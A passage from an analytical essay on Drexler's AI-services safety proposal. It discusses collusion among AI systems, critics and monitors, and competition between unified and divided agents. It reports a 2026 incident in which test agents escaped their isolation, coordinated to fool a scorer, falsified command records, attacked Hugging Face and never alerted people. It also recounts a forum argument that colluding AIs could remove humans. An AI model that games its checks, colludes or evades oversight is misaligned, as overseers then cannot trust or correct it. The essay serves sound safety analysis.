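3. If the step fails or the situation changes, return to 1. Otherwise, return to 2.

Each call is short, and each service forgets it afterwards. But the loop continues with the same goal until someone stops it. If the institute's staff cut off the laboratory, the next plan takes the lost access into account and may include a way to restore it. The loop then behaves like an agent that avoids interruption, although neither service has that aim. Many AI agents of 2026 are loops of roughly this kind, in which each call to the language model is a bounded job.

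Shah later explained the difference better. In the agent that most worries him, training optimises the whole system for one long-term goal, and nobody can find the plan inside it or change the goal. A separate planner makes plans for whatever goal someone gives it, and people can inspect each plan or compare it with a model that predicts what humans would approve. These advantages help only if the operator uses them. Shah and Wei Dai agreed that the issue was an important crux, but Shah did not think Drexler's arguments were strong enough that everyone should accept his position.

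Besides reading the plan, the institute could keep the goal out of the loop, so that the executor stops after ten steps and a person has to request the next plan. It could also bar the executor from reporting a loss of access to the plan maker. Both measures make the combination slower and less able to recover from ordinary problems, and speed and recovery are often the reasons for building it.

### Groups that form their own judgements

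In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how a group can be an agent. Their central problem resembles the voting circle but concerns judgements. Suppose the institute will test a compound in patients only if it is both effective and safe, and three services each give an opinion.

| Service | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Should the test go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
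| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each service's answers are consistent, but the majority holds that the compound is effective, that it is safe, and that the test should not go ahead. A group that votes on each question separately can therefore reach contradictory conclusions, and cannot reliably act on them.

Drexler could take this as further support for his claim that rational parts don't make a rational whole. List and Pettit draw a different lesson, because a group can avoid contradictions by changing how it decides. For instance, it can vote only on effectiveness and safety and derive the decision from those answers. The test then goes ahead, and the group's position is consistent even though two of its three members oppose the test. List and Pettit consider a group that reliably forms and acts on such positions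 an agent in its own right.

The operator of a set of services has a strong incentive to make this kind of change, since contradictory output is little use. After the change, an operator who inspects each service may learn little about what the whole set will do. Patchwork AGI raises the same difficulty about capabilities, and List and Pettit's argument extends it to judgements and goals.

A group agent in this sense is not necessarily dangerous. Courts and companies are group agents too, and the procedure in the example gives the institute a decision it can follow and check. The people who write the procedure largely determine what the group pursues. The risk grows if the services can rewrite the procedure themselves, or if the procedure rewards them as a group for a long-term result such as profit.

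### Processes that nobody directs

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes harm that requires no group agent. He calls its source a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry it out and continues even if someone removes or replaces one of them.

In his main example, companies adopt AI tools that automate management. The more automated companies negotiate and produce faster, so the others have to automate too or lose business. The companies increasingly trade with one another, and people gradually become unable to tell whether the whole system still serves them. The system keeps growing and uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air. No company intends this, but if one stops, its competitors take over its customers.

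Every service in this story could satisfy premise 4. The purchasing service buys materials at a good price, the design service improves a product, and neither has a motive to defeat its operator. The operators may want to stop but may not be able to afford to. Premise 4 therefore cannot show that a set of services is safe, because it rules out only harm that some component intends.

Even if the services in the story are doing their jobs badly, as one might object, doing them better wouldn't solve the problem of competition. A planning service that really served its owners would warn them that their company's growth was endangering their water supply, and that would address their ignorance. But an owner who knows that the river is drying up still gains little by being the only one to stop using it.

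Processes like these do not try to outwit the people who want to stop them, which is one of the most dangerous things the single agent would do. Governments can see that a river is drying up and tax or ban the activity that causes it, though companies may lobby against such measures. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a small financial precedent, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Regulators counted high-frequency trading programs, which act faster than people can supervise, among the contributing causes. An exchange can limit such a fall by halting all trading when prices drop too far, without first working out which program is to blame.

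## Would separate AI systems collude against their operators?

The institute with the pancreatic cancer programme can ask a toxicology service to check what its molecule-design service proposes. This check protects the institute only if the two services don't cooperate to mislead it, and premise 5 is that they won't.

Drexler asks how an operator could get reliable answers from a set of superintelligent question-answering systems, each of which might lie. The usual objection is that the systems would all tell the same lie. Drexler's answer is to design the set so that collusion fails. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish this answer.

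### Drexler's conditions

Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute lists five conditions that help collusion and five opposite conditions that disrupt it. He later added a sixth pair, on communication. A defector here is a system that breaks with the others and exposes the deception.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design he draws from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many | Several systems compete to propose answers |
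| **Defectors** | The plan works even if some systems refuse | The plan fails unless every system takes part | Many critics look for misleading answers |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have conflicting tasks |
| **Communication** | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through limited channels | Few links between systems |
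| **Decisions** | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden | Fixed copies that don't remember earlier problems |
| **Shared knowledge** | Every system knows that these conditions hold | Systems lack much of this knowledge | Each system learns only what its task requires |

Drexler argues that these designs add little burden because developers have other reasons to want them. For example, competing proposals improve the answers, and critics catch unintentional mistakes.

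A small calculation shows how the first two conditions work together. Suppose *n* systems could deceive the operator, but a single report would ruin the plan. Each system expects any other to stay silent with probability *q*. A successful deception is worth G to a system, exposing one is worth R, and a failed deception is worth nothing. Silence then pays only if

qⁿ⁻¹ × G > R.

If *q* is 0.9 and there are two systems, G only has to be 1.1 times R. With 20 systems, G has to be 7.4 times R, because all 19 others must stay silent. But if the plan can survive a few defectors, extra systems are much less of an obstacle and may even help by sharing the work.

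### How many critics are enough?

The AI critics Drexler proposes don't each have to be very good at catching deception. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 10 critics independently exposes a deception with probability 0.2. The deception gets past all of them with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

This result depends on the critics failing independently. If there is also a 0.3 chance that a shared cause makes all of them fail, the probability becomes

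0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

| Number of critics | Deception survives, independent critics | Deception survives, with a 0.3 chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 50 | Less than 0.0001 | 0.30 |

Adding critics cannot bring the last column below 0.3. Reducing the chance of a shared failure to 0.1 would help more, lowering the figure for 10 critics to about 0.20. Collusion is one possible cause of shared failure, but critics trained on the same data may also all miss the same errors without colluding.

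More critics also raise more false alarms. If each of the 10 critics wrongly objects to an honest answer 5% of the time, at least one will object to 40% of honest answers. The institute would have to either investigate all of these answers or require several objections before acting, and requiring several would make a deception easier to sustain.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Drexler returned to the argument in a 2022 post, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, and Yudkowsky answered him in the comments. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect that people can make 20 systems much smarter than themselves betray each other if all of the systems would do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy nobody has thought of, but they wouldn't need one, because each could work out how a range of possible partners would behave and cooperate if enough of them would cooperate in return.

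He expects *q* to be close to 1 because the systems can predict each other well. If *q* is 0.99, 20 systems do better by staying silent once G reaches 1.2 times R. He also expects G to be enormous, since the prize is control of the future.

Drexler replied that this didn't address his proposal. He cited Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who had complained that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. Because people were using that case to dismiss promising approaches to safety, Drexler thought it needed something like a theorem. Yudkowsky answered that there would be no formal proof, because some possible set of 20 superintelligences would surely contain a defector. In his view, the relevant question is which systems developers can actually produce with current training methods, when nobody understands what goes on inside them.

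In 2019, Drexler had already considered a version of Yudkowsky's scenario, a worst case in which nearly isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and independently decide to collude. He argues that systems this clever would also infer that different systems exist, including judges and competitors with opposed roles, and would see that joint deception is risky.

Systems with different goals may still collude. Yudkowsky argues that two systems can gain from cooperating unless their goals are almost exactly opposed. A commenter objected that two systems that both want the whole universe are rivals, so one might ally with people against the other. Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that the rivals could remove the humans and then toss a coin for the universe. If each values winning at 1 and being switched off at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5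 to each, so both prefer it to waiting while people decide whether to switch them off.

Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't join a bargain among AI systems because they can't predict the systems well enough to know which promises to trust. If people could predict them that well, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of many.

He also conceded that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked how anyone could use them to prevent a disaster when stronger systems arrived six months later. Drexler proposed using them for bounded work in engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that people could build strong defences first and whatever later systems planned would have limited effect.

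Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thinks only about one engineering problem, such as molecular machinery, though he still expected this to fail. An alarm would go off if the AI began to think about any minds, human or artificial. He considered this safer than a set of AIs that watch each other for deception, because those AIs have to understand minds, adversaries and deception to do their job. That is a serious drawback of the AI critics Drexler proposed. Yudkowsky's alternative keeps the first half of the case for services, withholding capabilities, but gives up the second, having AIs check each other.

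The disagreement depends largely on the kind of systems involved. Yudkowsky's argument is strong for systems that have long-term goals and can predict each other accurately. It is much weaker for services that satisfy premise 4, which gain nothing from controlling the future. Drexler is right that nobody has proved collusion inevitable, but an operator who relies on systems not colluding needs evidence that they won't.

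One participant in a related discussion found it plausible that a large, carefully designed ensemble could make collusion very unlikely. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained game between two AIs, the probability of collusion approaches 1 as they become superintelligent. His example was safety via debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate gives the systems opposed objectives, but there are only two of them and each sees everything the other says. If both decide to mislead the judge, there is no third system to object.

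He also suggested using AI where its answers affect only how fast a calculation runs. For example, a program that searches for the best schedule can use an AI to choose which options to try first, then check the results itself. Bad advice would slow the search but couldn't make the program accept a wrong answer, so colluding systems would have little to gain. This is a strong safeguard, but it covers only problems for which someone can write a reliable checker.

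### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated against their operator's wishes outside any planned test of collusion. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did.

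*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the main message board to a single agent with an impossible task. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. On 8 July, this agent left a request for help on an internal service that all the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

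The agents all needed an automatic scorer to pass their work. Within hours, they found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have just submitted the answers. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

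No single agent directed all of this, so the group was not simply one orchestrator with many tools. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, but it wasn't a main coordinator of the attack. The group was also not always well organised. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and some agents overwrote each other's work.

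This was collusion in the sense that matters for premise 5, because the agents evaded their isolation and worked together to deceive a check. It was milder than what Yudkowsky describes. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they meant to hide anything from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' commands, but the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer.

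The evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public details from the report. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model themselves, and they relied on AI to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. But they did have the agents' unedited reasoning, and they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their set.

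### Which of Drexler's conditions held

The agents were very similar. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI reports that agents began leaving notes for each other during training in May, and that it trained the internal model while an earlier message board was in use. The model may therefore have learned to look for a message board.

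The agents' similarity seems to have made cooperation easier. They often understood extremely terse messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because the writer and reader were copies of the same or similar models. Two agents also independently had the idea of creating personal mailboxes on the board. Copies of a model don't need to agree on a plan in advance if they tend to have the same ideas.

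OpenAI had tried to rule out free communication between the agents. On 6 July, it replaced the shared service and erased an earlier board while dealing with a security problem. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the next afternoon because the new service still gave them a way to do it. Drexler calls collusion fragile and easily disrupted, but his argument assumes that an operator can control what information reaches each system, as OpenAI wrongly believed it could.

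The board also created two more of his conditions. Agents that ran for days could see what others had done and respond to it, and they all knew they were working on similar problems. They also improved the board. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them published keys for this purpose.

Of the conditions that Drexler expects to make collusion harder, only the large number of agents was present, and it didn't help. Numbers hinder collusion mainly when one defector can ruin the plan. Here, one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out, but the attack continued without it, and each agent that joined added labor.

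Nearly all of Drexler's conditions for collusion were met, so his account predicts roughly what happened, and the incident doesn't refute it. But the incident shows how quickly a single overlooked channel can move supposedly isolated systems from the conditions in his table that hinder collusion to those that favor it.

### Agents that helped at their own expense

Drexler analyzes when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system. The agents in this incident were not consistently self-interested. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run for an experiment, but eventually agreed after others urged it to.

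Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, but they didn't check the classifications carefully. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a reason for 97 agents, an assignment from another agent for 25, and helping peers for 21; some agents gave more than one reason. Even so, the agents freely shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no attempts to free-ride on others' work.

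This weakens the protection that comes from removing the incentive to collude. The earlier calculation assumes that a system stays silent only when it expects to gain, but one with a habit of helping similar systems may do so even when it expects to lose. The habit could come from training, since an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Yudkowsky's superintelligences cooperate because they have worked out that they will benefit, whereas these agents often joined in with little deliberation. Collusion may therefore require less intelligence than either side of the 2022 debate assumed.

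### Would different systems have reported it?

None of the agents alerted a person, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and others reported their concerns to the message board instead. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so was about six in a million. This suggests that the agents shared a tendency not to alert anyone, much like the shared cause that limits a group of critics.

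But OpenAI hadn't given any of these agents the job of exposing the others, so the incident didn't test the critics Drexler proposed. One episode suggests that objections can work when the group has a rule for them. An agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to object. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were probably involved in the wider attack, and the objection stopped only that step.

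GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement shows that using a second model isn't enough to prevent collusion. It is weak evidence about how diverse systems would behave, because OpenAI made both models and describes them as comparable in scale. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, which suggests the behaviour isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. Those reports don't show that agents from rival companies would cooperate.

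AI systems can differ in their underlying models or in their objectives. Two unrelated models have a reason to share a method for cheating if both have to get past the same scorer. Two copies of one model might oppose each other if training rewarded one for exposing the other. Drexler's design calls for diversity in both models and objectives. An operator can assign opposed tasks fairly easily, but will find it harder to obtain models with substantially different histories if competition leads developers to rely on the same few models.

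The investigation also provided a little evidence of how well a related model works as a critic. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. According to a second analysis, the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues found no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to protect the agents, but could not rule it out. A critic that makes this kind of mistake would be much less useful to an operator, whether or not it is colluding.

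Developers could separate some of these causes by giving agents the same impossible tasks and message board, while varying whether the agents run on one company's models or several, and whether some earn a reward for reporting others. If mixed groups without a reward still kept silent, model diversity would contribute little to preventing collusion in Drexler's proposal. If rewarded agents reported even their own copies, the proposal might not need much model diversity.

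Reports also help only if people act on them. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. The calculation about critics assumes that a deception ends as soon as one critic exposes it, but here the agents went on using the message board for another week after people had found it.

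## Would developers keep services separate if a unified system worked better?

The Hugging Face attack gives operators reasons to mix models from different developers, limit communication between them and erase their memories between jobs. These precautions cost money or make the system less useful. If a competitor gets better results from one unified system, an operator may have to drop the precautions or lose its customers to a system without them. Premise 1 is that separate components can together provide broad capability, but to survive competition they also have to come close to the best unified system in quality and price.

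### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo presents this problem as a dilemma. The more powerful a service is, the harder it is to make sure it is safe by itself. But weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The institute with the cancer programme could face both difficulties. A molecule-design service that only turns a protein into a list of candidates is fairly easy to check. But if the best candidate fails in the laboratory, finding out why may take knowledge of the assay, the synthesis and the patients. The institute could give the design service all of this information and let it plan its own follow-up experiments, which would make it better at research but also more like the single agent. Or it could pass the question among six services that each have part of the answer, and perhaps never put the parts together.

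Ngo gives reasons to expect only a small middle ground where services are strong enough to compete and still easy to check, though he doesn't prove that there is none. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services also need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system. A unified system that picked up new tasks quickly would also spare developers the work of retraining. And developers who give each service a specific job have to divide the work in ways they can understand, whereas training can find better divisions that nobody would have thought of.

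He is more sympathetic to Drexler's forecast for the nearer future, in which services replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses people at nearly everything. His main worry is the period after developers can build unified agents, which he expects to overtake the services eventually because they will have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves.

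### Why a tool might become an agent

The writer Gwern Branwen made a related argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only provides information, and people decide what to do with it. An agent AI can act without waiting for them, which gives its owner an economic advantage. Gwern adds that agents will be better at thinking and learning, because both involve choices, such as which example to study next, how long to work on a problem, and when to look something up. A system trained to make these choices well should give better answers than one that follows a fixed procedure.

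For example, a literature-review service that works as a tool might summarise the fifty papers it receives. An agent might read three, notice that two conflict, find the original data and run its own calculation. The agent's review would probably be more useful, and the leading models of 2026 work this way.

This is good evidence that agency is useful within a task, but it doesn't show that a system needs long-term goals of its own. A service can choose what to read next during a task that lasts only a few hours. Shah also pointed out that in Drexler's model some services improve the thinking of others, so the collection can get this benefit without a unified agent. Even so, he sided with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

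### The dispute over end-to-end training

In end-to-end training, a single system learns to go from the raw input to the final result, and training adjusts every part of it to reduce errors in that result. The alternative is to divide the job into stages and build a component for each. Older translation programs, for example, had one component that proposed phrases and another that judged whether the result was fluent. The designers decide what passes from one stage to the next, so later stages can't use anything they leave out. End-to-end training avoids this loss, but it usually needs more data because nobody has told the system how to divide the task.

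Shah argued in 2019 that end-to-end systems had already overtaken structured ones in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. In 2021, he argued more precisely that, for any task, an end-to-end system does better on the kinds of cases it was trained on once it has enough data, computation and model capacity. Below that threshold, which is higher for harder tasks, the structured system usually does better.

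Shah expected unified systems to keep taking over tasks from structured ones, because data, computation and model capacity all tend to grow. He also expected people to keep using structured systems for new tasks that were still too difficult for unified ones. He thought this pattern would last until AI reached roughly human level and made no prediction beyond that. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to divide the most advanced work among separate services, and that work may also be the most dangerous. But the reason stops applying to each task once a unified system can do it better, so a safety plan can't depend on it.

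Shah's claim is about cases similar to those in training. He accepted that structured systems handle other cases better, and an operator may value that reliability more than a slightly higher average score.

### Drexler's replies

Drexler argued in 2019 that it isn't clear what end-to-end training would mean for a fully general system. Training needs inputs, outputs and a measure of success, and these are completely different for conversation, driving and AI research. He saw no compelling advantage in learning all these tasks in one undifferentiated network, especially since skills at the time transferred poorly even between similar video games.

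He also argued that the benefits of specialisation don't depend on human limits. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering at the same time because these subjects depend little on each other. A chemical plant manager has to coordinate all three, but the knowledge needed for that job overlaps only slightly with what the specialists know. Even a mind that could hold all this knowledge would gain very little by merging the specialists' daily work.

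In a later exchange with Shah, Drexler said that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are probably sparse, and that this follows from the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that the links look sparse because of human cognitive limits, though he admitted he didn't know how to argue for this. Another participant suggested testing the question by joining the internal layers of two networks that do unrelated tasks, such as playing a video game and translating Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

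The success of general language models weakens the case for separate services, but it doesn't settle the question, because one network can store unrelated skills without any of them helping the others. Still, if putting many skills in one network has few drawbacks, developers may do it simply because one model is easier to maintain than fifty.

Drexler's remaining reply is that a unified agent would be no simpler than a collection of services, because it would need all the same functions and some way of coordinating them. Putting them inside an opaque system hides that complexity without reducing it. Whatever mechanism integrates skills inside an agent could therefore also integrate services. For instance, services could exchange lists of numbers that people can't read, and developers could jointly train services that often work together.

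This is a reasonable answer to the claim that services must perform worse, but it gives up some of their safety. Drexler's controls rely on narrow and preferably readable messages between services. Shah objected that the more closely developers integrate services, the harder it becomes to tell what information any of them lacks. One commenter imagined a language service that serves a spelling corrector, a text classifier and a translator. Each of the three sends its errors back to the language service, which adjusts its internal representation to suit all three. The four services would then be trained as one network, even though a diagram would show them as separate.

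Drexler also doubted that developers had much reason to build unified agents. He argued that companies and armies want results, which services can deliver. Wei Dai replied that someone might build an agent quickly in the hope of taking over before anyone else had prepared defences. Shah guessed Drexler would answer that such an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the existing services. Wei Dai pointed out that Drexler would then have little need to discuss at such length how the world could defend itself against one.

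### What happened to the 2019 expectations

The table compares some of Drexler's expectations with AI development since then.

| Expectation in 2019 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Different specialised systems will provide different services. | One general language model can translate, summarise, write code and hold a conversation. |
| Training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks will have no compelling advantage. | Developers train general models first, then adapt them to particular jobs. |
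| Broadly capable systems will coordinate narrower ones. | Products combine models, tools and orchestrators, but many of the components are copies of one general model. |
| Unified agents will require conceptual breakthroughs, and practical incentives to build them will be weak. | Companies sell general models that work as agents for hours, on tasks that people set. |

Drexler's main example of a safe specialist was a translation system, but translation has become one of the many things a general model does, which counts against his forecast. He also thought it would be surprising if one network architecture were best for translating French, recognising faces and choosing moves in the board game Go. The transformer has since spread through both language and vision, although that doesn't prove it is the best design for every task.

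In 2023, Drexler acknowledged much of this. He had imagined specialised systems, and language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. He conceded that they significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about complexity, because they showed how one system could contain many functions. They also suggested that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Yet he still believed his abstract model fitted reality quite well, because people were using general models for particular tasks and connecting them to tools and other models.

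The problem with this defence is that Drexler defines a service by its function, so almost any useful AI product provides one, however it is built. He even writes in the 2019 report that anyone who thinks a unified agent could provide services that CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. This makes the abstract model very hard to refute, so its good fit with events is weak evidence for it.

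Drexler's testable predictions are more informative. He was largely right that companies would build products by connecting components, but wrong about what most of those components would be. His controls depend on the components, because an operator can't leave a skill out of a service if the model behind it already has that skill. His doubts about unified agents are harder to judge, because he meant agents that rebuild themselves and pursue their own long-term goals, while the agents on sale in 2026 mostly work on assignments. But strong demand for them suggests that he underestimated how much customers would pay for a system that can handle a long and varied job by itself.

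He also predicted in 2023 that the most versatile services would interpret people's wishes, coordinate other models, and come to act much like well-behaved general agents. That prediction looks accurate. He also expected their divided structure to make them easier to monitor and correct, but that depends on how developers divide the work, and so far they have divided it mainly to get better results.

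### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* provides the most direct evidence on when dividing the work gives better results. Researchers at Google and MIT tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in teams. Single agents and teams had the same tools, task instructions and computing budget. Without equal budgets, a team can easily look better just by doing more work in total.

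The researchers compared four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final component joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

The table shows how the best and worst teams did on five of the six sets of tasks. The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent's score.

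| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

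On the sixth set of tasks, operating a computer through typed commands, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, with enormous variation. Neither side of the dispute can therefore claim a general advantage from these results.

Records of individual runs help explain the differences. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent working through the same sources in order made less progress with each.

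This supports Drexler's claim about sparse links for some kinds of work. Financial analysis divides into parts that need little from each other until the end, but planning doesn't. A single agent has access to the whole history, whereas a team has to compress it into messages and loses some of it. In the cancer programme, the literature review would probably divide well, but finding out why a compound failed might not.

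The results also give some support to Shah. Teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, there will be less reason to divide tasks among agents as models improve. However, decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where its success rate was well above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than it on command-line tasks, where its success rate was well below. The statistical term that tests the pattern directly was also no longer significant in a stricter analysis that accounted for there being only six sets of tasks.

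A centralised team also took 27.7 turns on average, against 7.2 for a single agent, and the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token. An operator who pays for tokens therefore has a reason to merge components even when the team does slightly better.

All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each. Newer models may coordinate better, or they may need less help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger groups building applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. With more agents, both total and per-agent use rose. But token use doesn't show whether eight agents built better applications than one.

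### A theoretical case for dividing the work

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *Position* that systems of specialised agents have an exponential advantage over a single model. If this were true in practice, competition would favour services and Ngo's dilemma would largely disappear.

Part of their argument is that a single model has to compromise between tasks. Suppose that a model has one adjustable number, θ, and that two equally common tasks have these losses, or measures of error:

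L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (θ − 2)²

Specialist models for the two tasks have zero loss, with θ = 0 for the first task and θ = 2 for the second. A single model for both tasks has its lowest average loss at θ = 1, where its loss on each task is 1. Liao and colleagues call this the average trap.

The trap can disappear if the model has more than one number to adjust. With two numbers and an input that identifies the task, the model can use one number for each task, with no loss on either. Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and their instructions usually specify the task. The next step in the argument also rests on the assumption that the model is large enough to fit all its training examples, and a model that large is much less likely to be forced into a compromise.

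That step concerns how much data each system needs. Let N be the number of training examples and K the number of tasks. D is the number of dimensions needed to describe every possible input, and *d* is the number that matter for the most complicated single task. Leaving out constants, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists with a router: K × N^(−1/d)

With illustrative values of D = 20, *d* = 4, K = 10 and 100 million examples, the single model's error is about 0.40 and the specialists' is 0.10. With only 10,000 examples, the single model has the lower error, 0.63 compared with 1.0, because the estimate for the specialists adds up the errors of all ten. The two errors are equal at 100,000 examples.

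The exponential advantage comes entirely from assigning the single model the larger dimension, *D*. Liao and colleagues assume that real data occupy only a few simple, low-dimensional regions of the possible inputs, but they let only the specialists benefit from this structure. The single model has to learn as if the data could be anywhere. If a single network can find the same regions during training, its error also shrinks at a rate set by the lower dimension, *d*, and the exponential advantage disappears.

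The calculation also assumes that the tasks separate perfectly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. It leaves out any benefit that one skill has for another, such as how knowing geophysics helps someone translate a geophysics paper. Even if routing to specialists is better, the router and the specialists can all be parts of one network, as in a mixture-of-experts model. The theory therefore gives developers little reason to keep services separate.

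### Dividing for performance and dividing for control

Dividing work among agents may do nothing for safety, even when the team clearly outperforms a single agent. In the main experiments of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the agents in a team had the same base model and tools and differed mainly in their assigned roles, so the agent that read company filings could have done any of the other agents' jobs. The 80.8% gain in financial analysis came from working in parallel and didn't require limiting what any agent could do.

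If the institute adopted this design and gave each of six copies of one general model full access to the laboratory, the patient records and the internet, it might get excellent research. But if the literature-review copy went beyond its task, or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a paper, it could start the laboratory robot. Because all six copies would have the same training, if one tended to get around obstacles, the others probably would too.

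The orchestrator in centralised teams did provide a useful safeguard by checking the agents' work before combining it. In 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, agents working alone forgot relevant information they had already established, and centralised teams reduced this to 8.3%. But these mistakes were unintentional, and the experiments didn't test whether an orchestrator would notice an agent trying to deceive it, or object if it noticed.

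The experiments probably also overstate how well services kept separate for safety would compete with a unified system. Teams performed worse because they had to compress what they knew into messages, but they could still write freely to one another. Drexler's design would let much less information pass between components and might erase each component's memory after every job. These limits would further reduce performance on work like the Minecraft planning, where teams already did badly, though they may have little effect on work that divides easily into separate tasks.

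Mixing models could also reduce performance. The researchers tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Some of the loss presumably came from including weaker models, so it doesn't measure the effect of diversity alone. An operator who wants unrelated critics would still have to accept some models that aren't the best available.

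More encouragingly, centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse, for all three companies' models. If that holds for longer and more complex projects, the component in charge wouldn't have to be the most capable, which would make Ngo's worry about a powerful overseer less serious. So far the evidence comes from a single set of web-research tasks.

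Competition is therefore likely to weaken one half of the case for services more than the other. Developers have strong competitive reasons to use the same general model everywhere and let its copies communicate freely, which removes most of the differences that might prevent collusion. They have much less reason to connect every copy to every tool. The literature-review copy doesn't need the laboratory robot to do its job, so developers lose almost nothing by denying it access, even if it could operate the robot.

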